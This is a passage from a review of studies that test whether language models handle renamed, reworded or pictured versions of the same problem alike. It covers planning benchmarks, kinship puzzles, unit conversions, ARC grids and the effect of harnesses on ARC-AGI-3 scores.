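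Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, 45 of each of eight kinds from a 2023 planning competition. These included restacking blocks, running a lift and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Many tasks were far larger than those in earlier tests of language models, with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each task, without tools, and a program verified every plan.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Loss |
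|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 fits Claim B perfectly, since it solved no tasks once random names replaced the ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the study, hardly fits it. With random names, it solved nearly as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks. Planning ability alone does not explain the size of the loss. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about the same number of tasks with ordinary names, but with random names DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 fewer.

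Gemini 3.1 Pro's good results do not seem to depend on recognising the original problems behind the random names. Corrêa and colleagues read the model's reasoning, which Google makes available to users, and found that it regularly recognised four of the eight kinds of problem. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, from the structure of the rules. It never identified the other four. If it had relied on remembered solutions, it should have lost many more tasks on those four. But renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved from 141 to 134 on the problems it did not recognise and from 104 to 97 on the ones it did, a net loss of seven in each group.

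This comparison is inconclusive because the written reasoning may not show everything the model recognised. But recognising a puzzle would not be cheating anyway, because a person who noticed that number scrabble is noughts and crosses would have found the correspondence that, according to Claim B, models miss. Memory would be a problem only if the model could solve just the familiar puzzles, and its results on the other four kinds are evidence against that.

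Small differences in these results mean little, because each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more tasks of one kind with random names than with ordinary ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more of another kind. Chance could explain much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall loss of 14 tasks, but not plausibly the losses of GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1. Every model that solved any tasks did worse overall with random names.

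### Renaming by degrees

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on 40 small block-stacking tasks at five levels of renaming. It solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the facts and actions renamed, 47.5% with half renamed, 37.5% with three-quarters renamed and 40.0% with all of them renamed.

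The same 40 tasks appeared at every level, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the drop. Debnath and colleagues attribute all of it to how easily the model could interpret the names. But the drop is only 11 plans out of 40, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide (52 to 80% for the original names and 26 to 55% for complete renaming). The model could write at most 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) per answer. A single action name that was not in the renamed version also made the whole plan invalid, so a copying error counted as a planning failure.

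In the same paper, Qwen 2.5-72B was also tested on separately generated sets of 40 tasks, and solved 30% with ordinary names and 35% with renamed ones, which Debnath and colleagues could not explain. These sets contained different tasks, so they don't test renaming directly, and the graded experiment remains the better evidence. But the model's success with ordinary names was 67.5% on one set and 30% on another, a larger difference than the effect of renaming. Two smaller models each solved 40% of the ordinary tasks, but one solved 27.5% of the renamed tasks and the other solved none.

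### Random names and misleading names

Renaming a symbol removes the clue its name gave, and if the new name is an unrelated real word, it also adds a false one. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested both random strings and real words on models that were given the formal rules of a game and had to work out its state after several moves. Renaming reduced accuracy only mildly overall. Dictionary words reduced it most, apparently because their usual meanings conflicted with the rules. The paper suggests that random strings may be easier for models to tell apart than neutral labels such as "term1" and "term2", which look alike.

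Deliberately misleading names harm performance much more. Obadinma and Zhu (2026) report in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* that such names can reduce planning performance by over 70%, even on fairly easy tasks.

Computer programs raise the same issue, since a programmer can rename a variable without changing what the program does. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that models sometimes reached different conclusions about a program after such renaming. The paper does not treat reliance on names as simply a mistake. Names usually describe what code is for, so a model that uses them will usually be right. A function called "sort_ascending" that sorts in descending order would mislead many human readers too, at least at first.

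Designers can make a model ignore the names of interchangeable symbols, such as the variables in a formula. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) describes a transformer designed this way. The paper also cites earlier work in which changes that preserve a program's meaning reduced accuracy on coding tasks by up to 70%. Renaming was only one of those changes, so the figure does not measure the effect of names alone.

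### Family relations in invented words

In planning, a model has to find a long sequence of steps as well as cope with the names. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, used much shorter problems about family relations. In one, Julia is female, Ben and Eric are male, Ben is a parent of Eric, and Julia and Ben are siblings. The question is how Julia is related to Eric, and the answer is that she is his aunt.

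In the other version, the prompt defines "nuk(x, y)" as "x is a parent of y" and "wug(x, y)" as "x and y are siblings". It then gives the facts nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben). The people, the question and the answer are the same, and the model only has to use the definitions it was given.

Pashby made 500 such pairs and told four models to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. The presentation gap is the difference in accuracy between two presentations of the same problems. Because the problems come in pairs, it depends only on those that a model solved in one version and not the other:

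$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{solved only in ordinary words} - \text{solved only in invented words}}{500}.$$

Out of 500 problems, one Gemma model solved 135 only when they were worded with ordinary words and 2 only when they were worded with invented words, so its accuracy was 26.6 percentage points higher with ordinary words.

| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
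| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 5.4 |

The largest gap, for Qwen3.8-27B, is the hardest to interpret because the model often gave answers that were not among the fifteen accepted terms, such as "grandchild" where the problem called for a term that specified the sex. These answers counted as wrong and were more common with invented words. Among its answers that were accepted terms, 82.0% were right with ordinary words and 57.3% with invented words. The difference is still substantial, though the two percentages cover different sets of problems. The other three models almost always gave an accepted term.

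Most of Qwen3.8-Max's gap came from problems about great-aunts and great-uncles. When Pashby left out those 66 problems, the gap fell to 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. The other three models still had gaps of at least 9 points without those problems.

Pashby picks out one error that may be typical, but warns that a single chosen example cannot establish which errors are. Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is how Adam is related to Iris. All four models answered "son-in-law" when the problem used ordinary words. When it used invented words, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin. They evidently used the definition of the word for marriage but then either lost track of whom the question was about or stopped one step too early.

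The version with invented words also included definitions, which made the prompt longer, and it gave the facts in a formal notation instead of sentences, possibly in a different order. Pashby acknowledges that the gap reflects the combined effect of all these differences. A third version with ordinary words in the formal notation, such as "parent(Ben, Eric)", would help separate the effect of the notation from that of the words.

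Pashby's follow-up experiment suggests that some of the difficulty was in producing the answer. It used similar problems with irrelevant facts added, again with reasoning switched off. Gemma 4 31B had a gap of 35.6 points between ordinary and invented words, but only 4.0 when the prompt listed the fifteen possible answers, and 0.4 when it had to reply with a letter standing for one of them. Its accuracy with invented words rose from 56% to 92% with the list and 99% with the letters. Neither change gave any information about how Julia and Eric were related, so the model must have been able to combine the defined relations in most of the problems it had failed. Qwen3.8-27B did better with invented words than with ordinary ones when it had the list.

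Pashby concludes that these models' success at relational reasoning depends on how the problem is presented. This conclusion covers the whole process from reading to answering, so a model might still contain a procedure for combining relations that works equally well in any vocabulary, and fail because it does not reliably translate the problem into a form the procedure can use. Pashby allows for this but replies that translation is part of solving the problem. That seems right as a description of what users can expect, since it matters less to them which stage failed.

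### Equal quantities and a strict parser

Three-quarters of a litre, 0.75 litres and 750 millilitres are the same amount, so a calculation should give the same result whichever form the question uses. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested this with 3,600 arithmetic problems. Each had a standard version and one or more equivalents that used fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or smaller units.

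The standard version and its equivalents form an orbit, much like a picture and its rotated copies. Let $z_g$ be the model's answer to version $g$, after conversion to a common unit, and let $y$ be the right answer. A model has orbit correctness on a problem if

$$z_g = y \quad \text{for every version } g,$$

and orbit invariance if

$$z_g = z_h \quad \text{for every pair of versions } g \text{ and } h.$$

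Suppose a problem has three versions, and the right answer to each is 6 litres. A model that answers 6, 6 and 6 is correct and invariant. A model that answers 8, 8 and 8 is invariant but wrong. A model that answers 6, 6 and 8 is neither invariant nor correct on all three versions, but it would get full marks on a test that used only the first.

Atta-Duncan tested four open models, one of them in two compressed forms. They answered between 96.9% and 99.6% of the standard versions correctly. Orbit correctness, the share of problems a model got right in every version, was lower, at 84.8% to 98.1%. Orbit invariance, the share where its answer never changed, was almost equal to orbit correctness because models hardly ever gave the same wrong answer to every version.

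Orbit correctness is bound to be lower than ordinary accuracy, because a model has to answer every version of a problem correctly. The average orbit had 2.4 versions. If Mistral Small 4 had made errors at random at its standard rate of 3.1%, its orbit correctness would have been about 93%. It was 84.8%, so the form of the numbers did matter. Fractions lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points in every model except GPT-OSS-20B, while number words such as "twelve" made almost no difference to any model.

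The first scores looked far worse than this because of how the parser, the program that scored the answers, read numbers. The prompt asked for a final line with a number and a unit. The parser accepted "14940 liters" and the programmer's notation "1.494e4 liters", but not "1.494 × 10^4 liters", the usual way to write scientific notation. The prompt did not mention this restriction. Models given numbers in scientific notation often used it in their answers, and the parser rejected those answers. Atta-Duncan then converted the rejected notation into the accepted one and ran the same parser again.

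| Model, on problems in scientific notation | Correct at first | Correct after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, smaller file | 14.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, larger file | 22.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 98.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5% | 99.6% |

Mistral Small 4 added large numbers in scientific notation correctly almost every time, though a reader who saw only the first column could have concluded that it couldn't. Even Qwen3.5-9B's lower scores after conversion come mostly from answers that reached the length limit before they were finished. About 99% of its completed answers were right.

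Mistral Small 4 did have a real weakness that a more tolerant parser could not fix. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. It got 69.9% of the problems with converted units right, and 265 of its 301 errors were off by an exact power of ten. Nearly all of these came from two of the four types of problem in the test, so this weakness was far from general.

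Disagreement between versions might still be a useful warning that an answer is wrong. Atta-Duncan tested this by giving the models 120 problems in three equivalent forms. The answers differed in 122 cases across all the runs, and the majority answer was right in 121 of them. The models made too few errors on these problems to show how well the method detects them, but it produced many false alarms.

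### Rewriting the whole problem

The best-known earlier study of rewritten problems is GSM-Symbolic, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. According to Atta-Duncan, it turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with different names and numbers, and models' accuracy varied between versions. It was an influential warning against trusting a single benchmark score. It is a less direct test of Claim B, because changing the numbers makes a new problem with a new answer, and only changing the names re-represents the same problem.

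Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, kept the numbers and changed the form. In one of their problems, George rides out of town by bus at 20 miles an hour and walks back at 3 miles an hour, and the trip takes six hours. How far did he go? Each mile out of town takes 1/20 of an hour by bus and 1/3 of an hour on foot, so the equation is

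$$x\left(\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 6,$$

and the distance is 360/23, or about 15.7 miles. The models also received the equation by itself and a version that described it in words. All five changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, on some problems when the form changed, though the differences in average accuracy were modest.

These forms have the same answer, but the equation requires less work because the model doesn't have to derive it from the story. A difference in accuracy between them may therefore measure how well a model sets up equations. In a second condition, the models had to reply with only a Python program that computed the result. This did not reliably make their accuracy less dependent on the form of the problem, and most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures came from breaking the rules for the reply, not from wrong mathematics.

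Rewriting can also make a problem easier. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite problems in mathematics, logic and programming without seeing the answers. Some rewrites split the problem into smaller questions, some turned it into a different type of task, such as checking instead of calculating, and some removed the story and kept only the relations. Eight models then tried the original and rewritten versions, with the same instruction to reason step by step.

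The headline gain of 27.6 points, from 56.0% to 83.6% average accuracy, comes from choosing the best version of each problem after seeing which versions the model got right. A problem counted as solved if any version led to the right answer. On a question with two possible answers, a model whose answer changes between versions will get at least one right. The 83.6% is therefore an upper limit on what rewriting could achieve, and nobody could reach it in practice without already knowing the answers.

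Zhang and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from having more attempts. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the original problems was 43.7%. It rose to 54.8% when the model had six attempts at the original wording and only one had to succeed, to 60.3% with the original and five free paraphrases, and to 76.0% with the original and the structured rewrites. Extra attempts therefore explain about a third of the gain from 43.7% to 76.0%, and how the problem was posed seems to explain much of the rest.

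A useful method has to choose a version of the problem before anyone knows the result. Zhang and colleagues worked out which rewrites had suited which types of problem and gave these findings to GPT-4o. It then decided how to handle 1,064 new problems. The table gives the change in accuracy on the problems each method rewrote.

| How the version was chosen | Share of problems rewritten | Change on those problems, in points |
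|---|---|---|
| By GPT-4o, with the learned preferences | 19% | +11.0 |
| By GPT-4o, without them | 20% | −5.6 |
| At random, in similar proportions | 18% | +0.8 |

Because the successful method left most problems unchanged, it raised accuracy over the whole set by only about 2 points. The weaker models benefited most. On the rewritten problems, Llama-3.1-8B gained 31.2 points, while the other models gained 8.1 on average and GPT-5-mini gained 2.0. The figure for choosing without preferences is less reliable, because Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.0 point on the problems rewritten that way but 6.7 points over the whole set, even though four-fifths of the problems kept their original wording.

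The rewritten problems also may not always have been equivalent to the originals. A renamed planning task provably has the same solutions, but the evidence for these rewrites was the judgement of another language model and of people who checked a sample. Two checkers agreed on 95% of 240 rewrites. In one of the paper's successful examples, a programming task asked the model to add an item to a list, and the model changed the existing list, which failed the test. The rewritten version asked what the list should look like afterwards, and the model returned a new list, which passed. A human programmer could reasonably have read the first wording as the model did, so the rewrite may have resolved an ambiguity in the task rather than presented the same task in a better way.

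### What extra reasoning changes

Pashby also let the four models in the kinship study reason before answering, with budgets of up to 512 tokens, enough for a few short paragraphs. The table shows percentage accuracy with reasoning off and with the 512-token budget.

| Model | Ordinary words, off | Invented words, off | Ordinary words, 512 tokens | Invented words, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
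| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.2 | 39.8 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97.8 | 82.4 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

The first two models have higher starting scores here than in the main experiment because these runs let them work through the problem in the answer, and they often did. Even so, the gap nearly vanished in the three models that Pashby ran locally, because their accuracy with invented words rose. In Qwen3.8-Max the gap fell to 1.4 points, partly because its accuracy with ordinary words fell slightly.

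With a budget of only 32 tokens, all four models were less accurate on invented words than with reasoning off, so reasoning apparently helps only when the budget is large enough. Pashby suggests that the limit may have cut the models off before they finished reasoning and forced an answer.

A likely reason for the benefit is that the invented words add steps. To find Julia's relation to Eric without writing anything down, a model has to look up two definitions, combine them and choose the English word for the result before it produces the first word of its answer. If it can write, it can first replace wug(Julia, Ben) with "Julia and Ben are siblings" and then solve the easier problem, as a player who knows the magic square does with number scrabble. Pashby tried to test this explanation by telling the models not to translate, but they translated anyway, so it remains plausible but unproven.

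The planning results fit this too. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of its accuracy on tasks with random names, but it used many more reasoning tokens than on the ordinary versions, and on some tasks it reached its limit of 65,536. OpenAI's models improved between GPT-4.1, which solved no obfuscated tasks, and GPT-5, which solved 152. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning was the likely cause, though the two models differ in other ways too. GPT-OSS-20B, the only model in Atta-Duncan's study with reasoning switched on, also had the smallest difference between its accuracy on standard versions and its orbit correctness, at 1.5 points compared with 3.0 to 12.1 for the others.

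Claim B is therefore true of some models under some conditions, so a single verdict on "language models" would be misleading. Renaming alone makes many models fail on problems that are provably unchanged, and strict scoring does not fully explain these failures. But the gap ranges from a total loss in GPT-4.1 to a few per cent in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in the kinship problems 512 tokens of reasoning removed most of it. A model that needs extra reasoning to solve the renamed version still does not handle the two versions alike. Neither Corrêa and colleagues nor Pashby tested people on their renamed problems, so these studies do not show whether people would handle both versions alike.

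## The same problem as text and as a picture

The renamed planning and kinship problems were still text, so whatever a model had learned about reading text applied to both versions. When a written problem becomes a picture, the model receives completely different input. This change is a severe test of Claim B, that models fail on rewritten tasks which people treat as the same, because a model can pass only if its training has connected text with pictures.

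A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points with lines between some of them. Suppose there are four towns, with roads from A to B and from B to C, and none to D. A matrix can record this with a row and a column for each town and a 1 wherever a road joins two of them:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

To check whether someone can drive from A to C, a reader of the matrix finds the 1 in A's row, which leads to B, and then the 1 under C in B's row. With a drawing, the reader just follows the lines. A drawing has to put each town somewhere on the page, but the positions don't affect the answer, so countless drawings correspond to one matrix. Chess positions can also be shown as pictures of a board or written in notation, where "rnbqkbnr" can stand for Black's back row at the start of a game.

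### Two routes into one model

A vision-language model splits text into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers, which goes straight to the language part of the model. A picture first goes through a vision encoder, which typically divides it into small square patches and computes features for them. Another component, the projection, then converts these features into lists of numbers that the language part can use. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, suggest that training may give a picture and a text similar meanings inside the model without ensuring that the picture triggers the same reasoning as the text.

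A model may therefore answer the question about the towns wrongly because the encoder lost the line between A and B, or because the language part received both lines and failed to combine them. Accuracy on pictures alone doesn't show which happened.

### Graphs, chessboards and maps

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad comparison. It contains 1,887 problems in mathematics, science, graph algorithms and chess, each in one picture version and at least one text version. Claude 3 Opus was 28.7 percentage points less accurate with pictures than with text, GPT-4 Turbo 18.7 points and Gemini 1.0 Pro 14.9 points. The table shows percentage accuracy on two of the tasks. Guessing would give 50% on the first and 33% on the second.

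| Task | Presentation | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two points connected? | Drawing | 75.8 | 53.1 |
| | Matrix | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| | Story about driving between cities | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Who won the chess game? | Picture of the final board | 54.3 | 41.5 |
| | Layout of the pieces in letters | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| | Compact code for the position | 50.4 | 74.4 |
| | List of moves | 85.7 | 66.3 |

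The kind of text mattered about as much as whether the problem was given as text or as a picture. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better with the picture of the board than with two of the three written versions. It did best with the list of moves, which contains more information than the picture because it shows how the game reached the final position. Fu and colleagues also cite earlier findings that language models do better with formats that are common in their training data. It is therefore too simple to say that models do better with text, although Claude 3 Opus did worst with the picture in both tasks.

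These models are now old, but current ones still give different answers to the two forms. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models on two *IsoBench* tasks. They checked whether a model gave the same answer, right or wrong, from the text alone, the picture alone and both together. All three answers matched in 80.9% of problems about whether a function is even, odd or neither, but in only 54.6% of problems about the maximum flow through a network, such as the most water that a set of pipes can carry. When asked, the models gave answers implying that the two forms were interchangeable in 88.3% of the flow problems, so their own reports are a poor guide to their behaviour. Javadov and colleagues ran these tests without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning had almost closed the gap on the renamed kinship problems, but here a rerun of two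 models with it gave similar results.

*Compose and Fuse* (2025) reports that adding the picture to the text on *IsoBench* brought little or no improvement over text alone, and sometimes a slight loss. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing one written concept with a picture lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and further replacements raised the loss to about 20 points. Reasoning models lost less. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so the extra length of the input did not cause the loss.

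Two pictures of the same problem can differ as much as a picture and a text do. *ComplexityWorld* (Pan, Li and Tang, 2026) used a program to generate problems, draw each one in several ways and check any proposed solution. One kind of problem is to colour a map with three colours so that neighbouring regions have different colours. The first picture shows territories with borders, the second shows a network whose lines join neighbouring regions, and the third shows a table of which regions are neighbours. The study used six kinds of problem, with ten problems of each kind and three pictures per problem. The results table gives the percentage solved.

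| Solver | First form | Second form | Third form | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 56.7 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 41.7 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 38.3 | 33.3 | 63.3 | 15.0 |
| Codex, an agent that can run code | 96.7 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 91.7 |

As with orbit correctness, the last column is bound to be low for a weak model. But Qwen3.7-Plus solved nine of the sixty problems in the first form and failed each of them in another. MiMo-v2.5 did the same with eleven problems it had solved in the second form. Codex, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with tools and several rounds of work, was much more consistent. The experiment didn't include GPT-5.6 Sol on its own, so the benefit of the tools is unknown.

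On a separate set of 234 problems, Pan and colleagues replaced each picture with a structured text file that listed the same objects, relations and constraints. Qwen3.7-Plus's accuracy rose from 37.6% to 78.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 72.2% to 93.6%. Some of this gain probably came from listing the relations rather than from using text. The third form in the table above also made the relations explicit, usually as a table, and Qwen3.7-Plus solved 95% of these problems even though they were still pictures.

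### Coloured grids as numbers

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is the best-known set of puzzles that people usually see as pictures and models usually receive as text. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Models normally receive each grid as rows of digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. Most comparisons between people and models on ARC therefore also compare pictures with text.

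*ConceptARC* is a set of 480 simpler tasks of this kind, each about a basic idea such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that GPT-4V, which takes pictures, did substantially worse on it than the text-only GPT-4. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with reasoning models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Their team includes Melanie Mitchell, who also worked on the letter-string puzzles. The table shows the percentage of grids that each model got exactly right.

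| Model | Digits | Pictures | Digits, with Python | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |

People who saw pictures got 73.0% right, so o3 was ahead of them with digits and far behind with pictures. But the picture test was harder for the models because they had to write their answers as digits, while people coloured theirs in with an editing tool. A model given a picture therefore had to convert colours to numbers as well as solve the puzzle, and one wrong cell made the whole answer wrong.

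Beger and colleagues also checked whether right answers came from the rule the designers intended. They asked the models to state the rule in words along with each grid, and classified the replies by hand. In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, then by the number for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the intended rule was to choose the colour in the middle, but Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by choosing the second smallest of the least common numbers.

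These rules are shortcuts that the digits made possible, since nobody who saw only colours would think of sorting them by number. About 27% of o3's correct grids with digits came from an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because about 19% of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given digits would use the same shortcuts. They object to treating a high score with digits as proof that a model has formed the same abstractions as people.

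A solver that has grasped a rule should also be able to apply it to more than one grid. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each, all presented as digits. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. The best rate is still far above the roughly 1% expected from a model with an independent 63.5% chance on each grid. The results suggest that the model sometimes finds the whole rule and often finds one that works only on some grids. Small models can be much more limited. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply when the rule stayed the same and only the size of the grids changed.

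Models can do well on ARC when the tasks are presented as pictures. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained an image model from scratch on ARC data alone, then trained it further on each new task's examples. It solved 60.4% of the original tasks, close to the human average. For general-purpose models, *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that replacing the digits with images lowered accuracy, but combining the two worked better than either alone.

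### What the harness changes

The later ARC sets are harder, and models' scores on them have risen quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the grid puzzles. In preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues, models appeared to have overfitted to the standard digits on the first two versions, so GPT-6 Astra may score lower if the puzzles use other notations.

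ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people, not just the share of games solved. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9% in results published on the same day in September 2026. The difference came from the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

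With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses a long history instead of letting it overflow. The two famous scores also come from different reasoning settings, so the table compares the harnesses at equal settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
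|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results with GPT-6 Astra also support the point that the harness affects the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including its own, that compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only the lower figure came from the standard harness.

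The model receives the games as text throughout, and the harness determines how much of its earlier work it can still use. A chess player who forgot his plans after every move would play badly with a board or with only the notation. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is therefore not evidence for Claim B, and closing it would not show that a model handles pictures as well as text.

The games do show a model creating its own way to represent a problem. GPT-6 Astra's notes described the mechanisms in one game with a private shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and this better notation helped it plan several moves ahead.

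OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, the Brazilian site TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That score would be an improvement of a tenth of a point if it came from the provider adapter, but a large improvement if it came from the standard harness. Until ARC Prize publishes a result, a news report is weak evidence for either improvement.

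### Failures of sight or of reasoning

A model that fails on a picture of a problem might reason well enough but be unable to see the problem properly. A fair test is to have the model transcribe the picture and then solve the problem from its transcription. Lau and colleagues did this with 500 mathematics problems, using pictures that showed exactly the same words and formulas as the text, in black on a white background. The table gives percentage accuracy when the model worked from the original text, from its own transcription of the picture, and directly from the picture.

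| Model | Text | Own transcription | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 |

The loss from text to picture splits into two parts:

$$\text{text} - \text{picture} = (\text{text} - \text{transcription}) + (\text{transcription} - \text{picture}).$$

For Qwen3-VL-8B this is 4.66 = −0.87 + 5.53. The first part measures what the model loses by reading the problem for itself, and here it lost nothing. The whole gap is in the second part, which compares two ways of using a picture that the model can evidently read. An inability to read the picture therefore doesn't explain these failures. But the control shows only that the model can read the picture when asked to transcribe it, so it may still read less carefully when it is also trying to solve the problem.

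Lau and colleagues also report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers came with a correct transcription. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and got about a quarter of them wrong even when they were given as text. Most of its wrong answers would therefore have come with a correct transcription anyway. The model solved 73% of the problems it transcribed correctly but only 5 of the 16 it did not, which suggests that misreading lowered its accuracy somewhat.

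One possible cause is that models reason less carefully about pictures. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models wrote much shorter answers when a text arrived as an image, and often skipped the step-by-step working. Training them on their own written reasoning from the text versions narrowed the gap. Fu and colleagues had also noticed shorter answers to images in 2024. But Lau and colleagues checked answer length and ruled it out as an explanation for their own results, so the cause may differ between models or tests.

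The gap is smaller in newer models when the problems are easy for them. On the same mathematics problems, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored between 2.1 and 2.8 points lower with pictures than with text. Their text scores were already close to 96%, which left little room for a large gap. On graduate-level science questions, they lost between 4.2 and 10.1 points. That comparison did not include transcriptions, so misread formulas may account for some of the loss.

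Printed words are also unusually easy pictures to transcribe. Perception seems to matter much more with the ARC grids. Beger and colleagues noticed that models often got the size of a pictured grid wrong. Access to Python, often used with image-processing software, raised o3's score from 5.6% to 29.2%. It also stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the pictured tasks, more than it solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the rule for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. In many of the tasks where a model stated the rule but didn't solve the task, it had evidently found the right idea but failed to read the test grid accurately or to write out the answer.

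For 60% of the pictured tasks, o3 still did not state the intended rule. It may have misread the examples or failed to see what they had in common. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) proposes distinguishing these causes by using one stage to turn the images into descriptions and a second to look for the rule using only the descriptions. Fu and colleagues tried a simpler version on *IsoBench*, where translating the picture into text before solving raised accuracy on science problems by up to 14.4 points. Such a gain doesn't by itself show whether the model read the picture better or reasoned better, because writing a description may improve both.

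The perception reply is therefore strongest for coloured grids and weakest for printed text. In Lau and colleagues' experiment, each model could read the problem but solved the written version more often than the pictured one. It made full use of both abilities only when instructed to transcribe the picture first.

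## How people fare when the presentation changes

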